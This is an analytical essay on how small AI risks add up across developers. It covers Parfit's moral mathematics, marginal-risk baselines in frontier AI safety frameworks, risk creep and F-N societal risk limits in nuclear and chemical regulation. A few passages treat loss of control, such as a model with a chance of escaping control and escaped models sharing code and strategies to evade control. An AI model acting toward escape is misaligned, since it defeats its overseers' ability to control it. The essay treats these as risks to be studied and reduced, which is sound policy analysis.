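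The case comes from "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the five mistakes is ignoring very small chances. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each of a reactor's many components might have a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing and causing a catastrophe. With many reactors, this risk would soon be run a million times. If there were 100 reactors with 100 such components each (numbers that Parfit does not give), this would take 100 days, and the chance of a catastrophe by then would be about 63%.

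Parfit (1981) had already used the nuclear engineer example in *Correspondence*, a short letter to a philosophy journal, to argue that a one-in-a-million chance deserves attention when it could kill a million people. The book added that a tiny chance also deserves attention when people take it very many times. The second point is the one that applies to AI developers, because a company that dismisses its own risk as negligible is like an engineer who looks at only one component.

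Parfit's most famous example in the chapter is more controversial. A thousand "Harmless Torturers" each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they leave the victims in agony. Shrader-Frechette (1987), who had in mind people slightly harmed by the accidents at Chernobyl and Bhopal, agreed that such acts matter but found Parfit's three main arguments for this "highly questionable". The argument about AI doesn't depend on this dispute, which is about whether a harm can be too small to feel. As Parfit observed, it is plausible that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not that a very small chance is no chance.

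Parfit's argument supports counting every small risk at its true size. It does not show that the total must stay below a ceiling, because he would also count the benefits.

### Who answers for a total that nobody chose

Parfit counts dividing responsibility equally as another of the five mistakes. Under equal division, each of twelve developers would answer for a twelfth of the total. In one of his examples, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four people are ready to do this. A fifth could join them and claim a share of 20 lives, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. The fifth person should go elsewhere, because the miners will live either way. An equal share can badly misstate the difference that an act makes, which is what matters for the decision.

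But counting only the difference that each act makes can excuse everyone who jointly causes a harm. Parfit imagines two people, X and Y, who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, yet it is absurd to say that neither did wrong. Similarly, if several developers are each about to build a system that would escape control, any one of them can truthfully claim that stopping alone would not prevent the disaster.

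In 1984 Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He took the group who act together to be the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Here that group is X and Y. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not in the group because a change by X and Y would have been enough.

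This test works well when several developers could each cause the same accident, but it gives a strange result for misuse. If a terrorist could have used any of twelve models, the smallest group that could have prevented the attack is the terrorist alone, so the test assigns the developers no responsibility. If only one model had been suitable, its developer could have prevented the attack too. Taken literally, the test lets a developer escape responsibility because a competitor was equally careless.

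Parfit later decided that the whole appeal to groups had been a mistake. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft he labelled very rough, he argued that several people can together act wrongly even though each acts rightly given what the others do. He held that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, and that we should judge them by what each had reason to expect from his or her own act. Philosophers have continued to disagree about his original claim. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson denied that consequentialists, who judge acts by their effects, need to avoid the supposed mistake of looking only at single acts, while Eggleston defended Parfit's rejection of it but thought that this rejection conflicted with Parfit's criticism of equal shares.

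The change of view matters less for AI developers when their risks are small and independent, because each developer then adds about the same amount of risk whatever the others do. Parfit calls such effects "purely additive". Each developer can then answer for the harm it should expect to cause, and together these responsibilities cover the total expected harm.

The difficult cases are those in which one developer's restraint would change nothing unless others joined in. In 1988 Parfit thought that each person should still hold back if there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same, provided that holding back can't make things worse. But a developer that stops alone loses revenue, and its leaders may believe they are leaving the field to somebody less careful. Häggström lists both motives among the reasons companies continue despite the danger, along with the thought that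 someone else will build the technology if they don't. He adds that explaining the companies' behaviour does not excuse it.

Even so, a developer has more options than continuing or stopping alone. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit says that people who have done the best they could individually should also ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better. If they could have persuaded the group to do better, they ought to have done so. This duty still holds despite his later change of mind, because trying to persuade others is an individual act with its own effects. So a developer that stays within its own tolerance may still be at fault if it had a real chance to help bring about a collective limit and didn't try, or if it worked against one. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block dangerous models is an attempt to bring about such a limit. Governments share the responsibility,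 since they can change what all developers do at once.

### The case against any number

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to treating risk as something to add up and compare with benefits, as the argument has done so far. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, a conference talk, Hansson (2000) gives the example of a polluting industry whose economic advantages to the Swedish population outweigh the total harm to health. The people who live nearby bear all of the health risk and receive much less of the money. Comparing the totals doesn't reveal this problem, because it ignores who gains and who is in danger.

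Hansson starts from the individual, proposing that everyone has a prima facie right (one that other considerations can override) not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others. He thinks that, except in unusual cases, only the person's own interest should override this right. Whoever imposes a risk on a particular person, whom Hansson calls "Ms Smith", has to justify exposing her, not just show that the risk is acceptable in general. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson 2003) builds a fuller theory from the same starting point.

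If Hansson is right, the argument about parts and wholes should not assume that each developer's risk is acceptable on its own, because the company that accepted the risk is the one that profits from it. A collective limit would not fully meet his objection, since the total risk could stay below the limit while falling mainly on people who gained nothing. Ms Smith still has good reason to care about the total. Each of twelve developers might show that its model alone benefits her more than it endangers her, but if the benefits overlap and the risks add up, the twelve models together may leave her worse off.

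Ms Smith can't settle the matter by refusing consent. Häggström notes that giving everyone a veto would in effect forbid any project that affects many people. Hansson, however, thinks anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore looks to democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks no such election has taken place.

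There is also a more practical case against numerical limits. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that people almost never know the true probabilities outside a casino. Even when experts give an exact figure, the chance that they are wrong may account for most of the danger. It might therefore be better to require every developer to reduce its risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or to meet fixed standards for security and testing. An inspector can check whether a company has installed a safeguard but can't check whether its risk is 1 in 1,000. A numerical limit can also leave a company that is comfortably below it with no reason to improve.

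These are good reasons to have such rules, but weaker reasons to rely on them alone. If 120 developers each do everything practicable, the total risk is roughly ten times what it would be with twelve developers doing the same, provided the risks are independent and small. The two approaches can also be combined, as they already are in British nuclear regulation.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer address the problem of unreliable estimates in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reply that responsible engineers put a number on their uncertainty, even when the number is a guess, and then revise it. They say NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds that would make it stop. Critics would dispute any figures that AI companies published, and Collman and colleagues see that as much of the benefit, because at present there are no figures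 to correct. They want developers to estimate the whole risk that an approach poses to society, including dangers that nobody has yet identified. Each estimate would still cover only one developer's approach, so somebody would have to combine it with the others.

If honest estimates of the total risk ranged from 0.01% to 10% a year (an invented range), nobody could say whether the industry was meeting a limit of 0.1%. Development would then continue if regulators had to show that the limit had been broken, but if the burden of proof were on developers, as Häggström would prefer, it would stop until they could show that they were within the limit.

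Some people would reject a numerical limit for the opposite reason, because they think no probability of human extinction is acceptable. This view has a moral appeal that the calculations lack, since it rules out risking everyone's life for better software. But every activity has some minute chance of contributing to a global disaster, so a strict ban on any such chance would forbid even driving. Häggström mentions the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War.

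A defender of zero tolerance can avoid this by ignoring chances below some very low level. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that moral theories with absolute prohibitions can guide people facing risk if they ignore sufficiently small chances of breaking a prohibition. But the defender must then decide whether the threshold applies to each developer or to all of them together. If each developer may ignore any chance below one in a million, the problem of Parfit's engineers returns, because enough releases will add up to a serious risk. If one in a million is the most that all developers together may impose, zero tolerance has become a very strict collective limit.

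## Measuring added risk against competitors' models

A developer can also get a small figure without ignoring anything, by counting only its model's marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds relative to a stated baseline. If people can already get help with a weapon from other models, one more model that gives the same help may change little.

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Testers can give the same laboratory problem to two groups of novices, one with a model and one without, and compare how they do, even though nobody knows how likely a biological attack is. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call the approach sensible in general, but they worry about developers who use a competitor's model as the baseline.

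### How the baseline changes the answer

A developer can compare its new model with a world without AI, the models available on a fixed past date, its own previous model, or competitors' current models. The table shows an invented case in which the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack rises as each model becomes available.

| Baseline | Yearly chance of an attack before the new model | Chance with the new model | Marginal risk |
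|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 9 in 10,000 |
| The best models of 2023 | 2 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |
| The developer's previous model | 6 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| A competitor's current model | 9 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The public faces the same total risk in every row, yet the developer can truthfully report an increase of nine in 10,000 or one in 10,000, depending on the baseline. If it tolerates an increase of up to five in 10,000, the model fails against the two older baselines and passes against the two newer ones. When two models are close substitutes, the one released second shows a smaller increase because the first has already raised the baseline.

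Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. A developer that lowers its safeguards to match a competitor is instead comparing itself with a weaker performer. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

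### What six developers wrote

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to risk relative to competitors' models, openly or by implication.

| Developer | Provision as it stood in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
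| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It could adjust security levels if a model was not meaningfully different in ability from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model was "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
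| Amazon | It considered whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools |

Only the first three provisions expressly let a developer weaken its protections because of what someone else has released. Amazon's provision is the least clear fit for this group, because the example of an existing tool in its framework is internet search.

If two models could each enable the same attack, Meta's test, taken literally, classifies neither as critical. Kasirzadeh found the same gap in Anthropic's first definition of a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

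OpenAI attached the most conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Developers have rewritten some of these provisions. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company dropped that line in September 2025 but kept the provision on security levels. OpenAI's clause comes from its *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of such changes, by August 19, 2026 the featured resources on OpenAI's safety page listed newer documents instead of that framework, though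 this change does not itself repeal the framework.

### How Anthropic's exception became part of its ordinary judgement

Anthropic's clause has changed the most. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments and only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help defend against it. In October 2024 it introduced the broader clause in the table, under which it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

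That clause was an exception to a rule that Anthropic must have certain safeguards in place. Version 3.4 of its policy no longer lists required safeguards for future models, so the exception is no longer needed. Anthropic instead considers competitors as part of its ordinary decision, through what it calls "marginal risk analysis", which means arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other systems unavoidably pose.

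The company has to explain itself when it relies on this argument and considers the risk from the whole industry high. Its Risk Report must then cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how far the comparison influenced its assessment
- what benefits it expects from going ahead
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. This helps anyone estimating the total risk, because marginal figures alone would leave most of it out.

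One part of the policy still uses a fixed baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace expertise that a team would otherwise have to recruit from a small number of specialists, and the company suggests imagining a world with only the best models of 2023. A model could therefore cross the threshold when compared with 2023's models, and Anthropic could still release it partly because of what competitors offer today.

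Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay its own models until it can. This promise does not apply if even one of those competitors can't make such arguments. If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could introduce it at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay its models.

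Opinions of the 2026 rewrite differ. An Anthropic insider, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. The critic Nathan Calvin, cited in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

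### The case for looking at competitors

Suppose a competitor releases a model that will help with a dangerous task, and yours is equally capable but refuses. Anyone your model refuses can use the competitor's, so your safeguards now prevent little harm, though they still cost money, delay releases and sometimes block a legitimate biologist. Anthropic made this argument in its 2025 policy, which called the extra risk from lowering its safeguards in such a case "small". OpenAI similarly wrote that another developer's release could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. The other four companies gave no detailed justification.

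Anthropic has since added a broader argument that if one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument goes beyond measuring marginal risk because it depends on how competitors would behave if a careful developer fell behind.

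Holding back puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, which Anthropic has accepted. When it delayed training its next model by six weeks, Amodei called the delay significant given the competition between US companies, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. On November 30, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A developer can evidently hold itself to a stricter standard than its policy requires, at least for a time, but it is much less clear how long it could do so while competitors kept releasing models.

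### What a developer would have to know

A developer that uses a competitor's model as a reason to lower its own safeguards has to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as it seems. Developers find it hard to establish how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a higher safety level while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required it. A developer assessing a competitor's model may have only published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods.

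The developer must also show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and others, such as measures taken before release, can't be seen in a model's behaviour. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of judging even their own safeguards.

A developer can more easily justify lowering its safeguards if it overestimates a competitor's abilities or underestimates the competitor's safeguards. Competitive pressure encourages both mistakes. If developer B underestimates A's safeguards and lowers its own, C can then correctly cite B as a competitor with weak safeguards.

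Developers could measure added risk better if they shared information, and they have sometimes worked together on evaluations. But even a developer that knew everything about a competitor's model could not conclude from this that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk unchanged.

### When lower safeguards would leave the total unchanged

For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions. People who want to cause harm must know about the competitor's less guarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

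The first two conditions are questionable. Some would-be attackers will try the best-known model and never learn that a lesser-known one would have helped them. Others will know about an open-weight model but lack the equipment or skill to run it. Suppose 70 out of 100 people who want to misuse a model would find and use the competitor's if yours refused. Your safeguards would lose much of their value, but they would still stop the other 30. The third condition is unlikely to hold, since Jones and colleagues found pairs of models that could do together what neither could do alone.

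Accidents are different because they depend on how many people use a model, and one company's accidents add to another's. Williams and colleagues mention dangerous health advice, help with suicide and the mental health problems sometimes called "AI psychosis". These are not the catastrophes the frameworks address, but they illustrate the problem. Suppose a model with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each year, and strong safeguards cut this to one in five million. A competitor with weak safeguards and 10 million users harms 10 people a year. If your model has 100 million users, adopting the competitor's standard raises the number it harms each year from 20 to 100.

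The argument for matching a competitor is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second model with the same chance roughly doubles the risk, unless both would fail for the same reason. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, or interact in other ways that make them harder to control.

Measuring added risk against competitors' models is easiest to defend for security against theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model's parameters if a model that does the same job is free to download. Williams and colleagues say the EU Code of Practice appears to allow comparison with open models for security risks, which its sixth commitment covers. They find it less clear whether the Code allows a similar comparison for safety risks, which the fifth commitment covers. A provider therefore can't be sure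 that the Code allows it to lower its safeguards against misuse because of a competitor.

Lowering safeguards may also expose a company to lawsuits, because arguing that the harm would have happened anyway is not always a defence. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would still hold every operator liable. A developer that had introduced a safeguard and later removed it would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. The brief does not give a full legal analysis.

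### Risk creep

Even if every developer measured its marginal risk correctly, the total risk could keep rising. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep", in which several models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but the additions compound. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were the six developers in the table of provisions.

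Suppose a rule allows each release to raise the current level of risk by up to 5%. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, risk has risen by 63% (1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63), although every release passed. The next table starts from a risk of 100 and compares this rule with two others. It also shows the result after 48 releases, which is one year's total if twelve developers each release four models.

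| Rule | After 10 releases | After 48 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Each release may add 5% to the current level | 163 | 1,040 |
| Each release may add 5% of the starting level | 150 | 340 |
| All releases together may add 5% to the starting level | 105 | 105 |

These are the maximums each rule permits, not forecasts. Better defences, stronger safeguards and the retirement of old models could all lower the risk. But only the last rule caps the total, because it measures all releases together against a fixed baseline. Applying a fixed baseline to each release separately doesn't cap the total, as the second row shows.

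Risk creep can also be hard to see. If a test can't detect differences smaller than 10%, each of ten successive 5% increases will look like no change. Comparing the tenth release with the original baseline would reveal the total increase.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor gives only partial protection against this. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attempts at misuse, and a competitor's stop 90. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards so that they stopped 91, it would still be more protective, but nine attempts would get through instead of one. Whether the clause allows this depends on what counts as a "meaningful" increase in overall risk, which, as Williams and colleagues point out, a company would first have to decide.

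When the baseline depends on competitors' models, the least responsible developer can set it for everyone, even if that developer has no policy of comparing itself with others. Meta, for instance, said it would consider benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. If that led Meta to release a model with fewer safeguards, competitors could treat that model as their new baseline.

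### What a fixed baseline costs

A fixed baseline prevents this drift, but it can require a careful developer to give up a lot while reducing risk only slightly. In the example with four baselines, suppose the developer has promised not to release a model that would leave total risk more than five in 10,000 above the 2023 level. The competitor's model has already brought it to seven above. The developer must now withhold its new model, and any later one that doesn't reduce the total, while the competitor keeps selling. Withholding the new model keeps the yearly risk at nine in 10,000 instead of ten.

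The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues against fixed baselines because they could put developers at a disadvantage if competitors use weaker safeguards, and because companies may be unable to sustain them without industry-wide or international standards. It adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a level of risk from 2023 may stop being a sensible reference point.

This is a strong argument against expecting one company to keep total risk down alone, but it doesn't justify changing the baseline whenever a competitor releases a model. If the same rule had applied to the competitor, its model would also have needed better safeguards, and the careful developer would not have borne the whole burden.

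As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. If every developer took part, none could be the first to lower its standards. But a developer outside the arrangement could still lower its standards, and the others would then be free to follow.

### Whether marginal risk belongs in policy

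One critic has argued online against making marginal risk an accepted part of AI policy. He imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering a second, equally careless laboratory wouldn't make the first one's conduct acceptable. His main complaint is that developers should be agreeing with one another not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and that judging each developer only by the risk it adds takes the others' recklessness as given.

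He also notices that a developer can get around a limit on marginal risk by releasing smaller upgrades more often. A release that would raise risk by 63% fails a 5% limit, but ten releases that each raise it by 5% can reach the same level. A limit on how fast each developer may raise risk would close this gap for a single developer but fail with several. If ten developers each raise risk by 1% a month, together they raise it by about 10% a month, which would more than triple it in a year.

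A reader replied that nobody justifies work on advanced AI this way, and that people do it because they think their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. The critic answered that he was objecting to the concept's official status, not to anyone's personal reasons. The reader's reply describes part of Anthropic's position, since the company claims that its safety research and advocacy make the world safer. But a developer that claims to lower the total risk needs evidence that it does so, not just evidence that it adds little risk. The other main reply was the calculation with three developers, in which removing one barely reduces the danger. This weakens the case for any one developer to stop alone, but it doesn't answer the critic's point about cooperation, because all three could still remove the danger by stopping together.

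His objection goes too far if it means that nobody should measure marginal risk, because a regulator deciding whether to allow one more release needs to know what that release would add. The regulator also needs to compare the new total with a limit. In the example with four baselines, if society had set that limit at nine in 10,000, the competitor's model would already have reached it, and the regulator would have to refuse a new model that added only one in 10,000.

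## Whether a societal risk limit applies to a plant, a site or an industry

Before a regulator can compare a total risk with a limit, somebody has to choose what the limit covers. The nuclear and chemical industries have applied their numerical limits to a single accident scenario, a reactor, a site, a kilometre of road or a whole country. This choice can determine whether the same physical danger meets the limit.

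### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the probability that a particular person dies in an accident in a given year. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calculates it by multiplying the probability of the accident by the probability that the accident would kill that person. If a tank has a 1-in-10,000 chance of exploding each year, and an explosion would kill one in ten of the people at a certain spot, the individual risk there is one in 100,000. (These numbers are invented.)

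Societal risk is the risk of accidents that harm many people at once, so it depends on how many people an accident could reach. The total can grow while each person's risk stays the same. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. A thousand such cars would kill one person per century on average, while 10 million would kill 100 people a year. The public may well object to those deaths, although the risk from each car has not changed.

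Analysts treat individual risk near a chemical plant as a property of a place. Nussey, Pantony and Smallwood describe in *Health and Safety Executive's Risk Assessment Tool RISKAT* how Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calculates individual and societal risk. Analysts list the ways a plant could release something dangerous, estimate how often each would happen, and work out how far the gas or fire would spread in different weather. They add up the risks from all these releases to get the individual risk at every spot on a map. For societal risk, they lay each danger zone over a map of where people live, turn it to at least twelve wind directions, and count the people inside.

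Dutch rules limit the individual risk at houses and schools near a hazardous plant to one in a million per year, a risk that would shorten an average life by about a day. A country could build any number of plants without breaking this limit if they were far enough apart, but its societal risk would rise with every plant.

### How to read an F-N curve

An F-N curve has the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and, up the side, the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a plant could have a fire that kills 10 people once in 10,000 years and an explosion that kills 100 people once in 100,000 years. F is then 11 in 100,000 at N = 10, because it counts both accidents, and 1 in 100,000 at N = 100. The curve never rises from left to right, because F at each point includes all larger accidents.

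To set a limit, a regulator draws a line on the same graph, and a plant fails if its curve crosses the line at any point. The usual formula is:

F(N) ≤ C / N<sup>α</sup>

C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α sets how steeply the line falls. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, so a single accident scenario has the same expected number of deaths wherever it is on the line (Høj, *F-N Criterion lines*). If α is 2, the larger accident has to be a hundred times rarer.

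There is only weak evidence that the public minds one disaster with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 separate deaths, although engineers who use the steeper line often argue that it does. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports that a literature review found little sign of such an aversion, but that people react more strongly to some kinds of accident, including those for which they can blame a company or government.

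### How splitting a plant can double the permitted risk

Dutch authorities apply the line 10<sup>−3</sup>/N² (C = 10<sup>−3</sup>, α = 2) to each hazardous establishment. The table shows the combined risk from several identical plants that are each exactly on that line.

| Size of accident | One plant (the limit) | Two plants | Ten plants | 1,000 plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more deaths | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100 years |
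| 100 or more deaths | Once in 10 million years | Once in 5 million years | Once in a million years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 1,000 or more deaths | Once in a billion years | Once in 500 million years | Once in 100 million years | Once in a million years |

Frequencies add at every size of accident, so the total for n such plants is n times the frequency on the line. This assumes that the accidents happen separately. If an explosion at one plant set off an explosion at another, the two would form a single larger accident. This matters most for clustered plants, such as those at Canvey Island and Rijnmond.

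Suppose that two of these plants are the two halves of one site. The site has twice the permitted risk, so it fails. If the owner transfers one half to a separate company, and the regulator applies the limit to each company, both halves pass. The permitted risk has then doubled without any physical change to the site.

Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, says the rules once contained an indirect defence against this problem. Once the site had split, each company became the other's neighbour, and the risk to individual neighbours had to be within a limit. It would almost certainly have exceeded that limit, so one of the companies would have had to close. A government decree dropped this provision in 2004. British officials have worried about a similar problem, which O'Donnell calls "salami slicing".

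Two allowances can be fair when two companies run plants at opposite ends of a country, since the country gets the products of both. Splitting one site in two doubles the allowance without adding any products or changing the tanks or the people living near them. Jongejan also objects to using the same limit for large and small establishments. He thinks a societal risk limit should balance danger against the cost of reducing it, which varies from plant to plant.

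Roads have no natural unit for a risk limit. The Dutch limit for transporting dangerous goods is 10<sup>−2</sup>/N² per year for each kilometre. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes. On the first, every kilometre is exactly at the limit. On the second, one kilometre has five times the permitted risk and the other 24 have very little. Only the first route passes, although its total risk is nearly five times as high if those 24 kilometres add almost nothing. He also draws a line of 1.5/N² that just touches the estimated curve for all dangerous goods carried by road in the Netherlands. If 150 kilometres of road were exactly at the limit, they would account for that entire total.

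One Danish method applies the limit to an even smaller unit, the individual accident scenario. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* criticises the method because it doesn't explain how to add the scenarios together. A plant with ten accident scenarios that would each kill ten people could therefore pass the test for each one, even if their combined risk was too high.

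### When swapping aircraft changes the verdict

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that F-N lines are inconsistent even when a regulator gives a combined system the sum of its parts' allowances. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, say the argument rests on the requirement that if two systems are each just tolerable, the pair should also be just tolerable when the regulator adds their limits.

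F-N lines don't always meet this requirement. Evans and Høj consider a limit of 1/N accidents a year with N or more deaths, and two systems that are each exactly at that limit. One kills 10 people once every ten years, and the other kills 100 people once a century. The combined limit is 2/N, and the two systems together are well below it. It allows 0.2 accidents a year with ten or more deaths, and they have 0.11, or 55% of what is allowed. For accidents with 100 or more deaths, they have 50%.

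This happens because the regulator judges a curve only at the point where it is highest relative to the line. Each system uses its whole allowance at one size of accident and leaves some of it unused at others. Combining the systems lets each use the allowance that the other left unused.

Jongejan cites an example from Evans and Verlander in which moving activities between two airlines can change whether their risks are acceptable. With the numbers above, this could happen if one airline flew only small aircraft, the other flew only large ones, and both were exactly at their limits. If they swapped half their fleets, each would use only 55% of its limit and could grow by about 80% before reaching it. After the swap, the same aircraft would still carry the same passengers, and the expected number of deaths would be unchanged.

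Evans and Verlander would prefer regulators to minimise expected disutility, or average harm, which adds up to the same total however the regulator groups the aircraft. But the regulator would still have to decide how many allowances to give out. If it allowed every company the same average harm, a company could double its allowance by splitting in two.

Jongejan accepts that F-N lines are hard to reconcile with expected utility theory but thinks they can still be useful for roughly balancing risk against other interests. That seems fair if a regulator treats a risk curve that crosses the line as a reason to look more closely. A rule that rejects an activity because its curve slightly crosses the line at one point is harder to defend.

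### What the British and Dutch criteria leave out

HSE's best-known criterion for societal risk, a single point proposed in 2001, is that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. O'Donnell describes this as a basic limit of tolerability for cases such as a chemical "site or complex" beside a housing estate. The words "or complex" leave it somewhat unclear what the limit applies to, since a complex may contain several companies' plants.

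A single point also leaves out most of the curve. A site with a 1-in-6,000 chance per year of killing 5,000 people would meet the criterion, and so would one that killed 40 people every decade. Other rules would presumably stop both. By 2009 HSE was considering lines on the F-N graph to cover other sizes of accident, but Britain still had no widely agreed criteria for societal risk.

The criterion doesn't limit the total risk from all sites either. HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. Together, those 50 sites would be expected to have more than one such accident per century. If all 1,400 were exactly at the criterion's limit, there would be one every three and a half years on average. The real frequency is probably lower than HSE's estimates imply, because its assessments for land-use planning are deliberately cautious.

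Risk can build up around one site in the same way. HSE's standard advice to local planners considered how many people a new development would bring, but O'Donnell says it left out the people already living nearby. A town could therefore approve one housing estate after another, each acceptable on its own, while the number of people a single explosion could kill kept growing. HSE was testing the use of societal risk in planning partly to deal with this.

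The Dutch line covers accidents of every size, but it doesn't account for the number of establishments or what each one produces. According to TU Delft, local authorities can allow a plant to exceed the line if they explain why, and they have to justify the risk even when the plant is below it.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) found that European countries had converged on roughly the same line for societal risk. A country with 2,000 plants on that line would have ten times the total risk of a country with 200. Stallen, Geerts and Vrijling (1996), in *Three Conceptions of Quantified Societal Risk*, argued that local limits should be consistent with any wider interests involved. A line chosen without regard to the number of plants can't guarantee that consistency.

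### A reactor, a site or the world's fleet

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for nuclear power in 1986. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% (about one in two million per year) to the risk of prompt accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. The plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% (about one in 500,000 per year) to the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles.

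Both figures describe the risk to an average person near one plant, so they don't become stricter as a country builds more plants. The Commission also set a qualitative societal goal, that nuclear power should be about as safe as competing ways of generating electricity, or safer, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. But it measured this goal by the cancer figure for nearby residents, not by a national total.

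Calculating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and radiation doses. US regulators therefore rely heavily on two simpler benchmarks. Severe damage to the reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release of radioactive material before people can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so the total risk allowed at a site grows with each reactor. Six reactors at one site that each just met the core-damage benchmark would together have such an accident about once in 1,700 years on average.

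People living beside that site face the risk from all six reactors, which is the main reason for setting a limit per site. Reactors on one site can also fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami cut off power to several reactors and three cores melted. Assessing each reactor by itself can miss shared causes and the difficulty of managing several emergencies at once.

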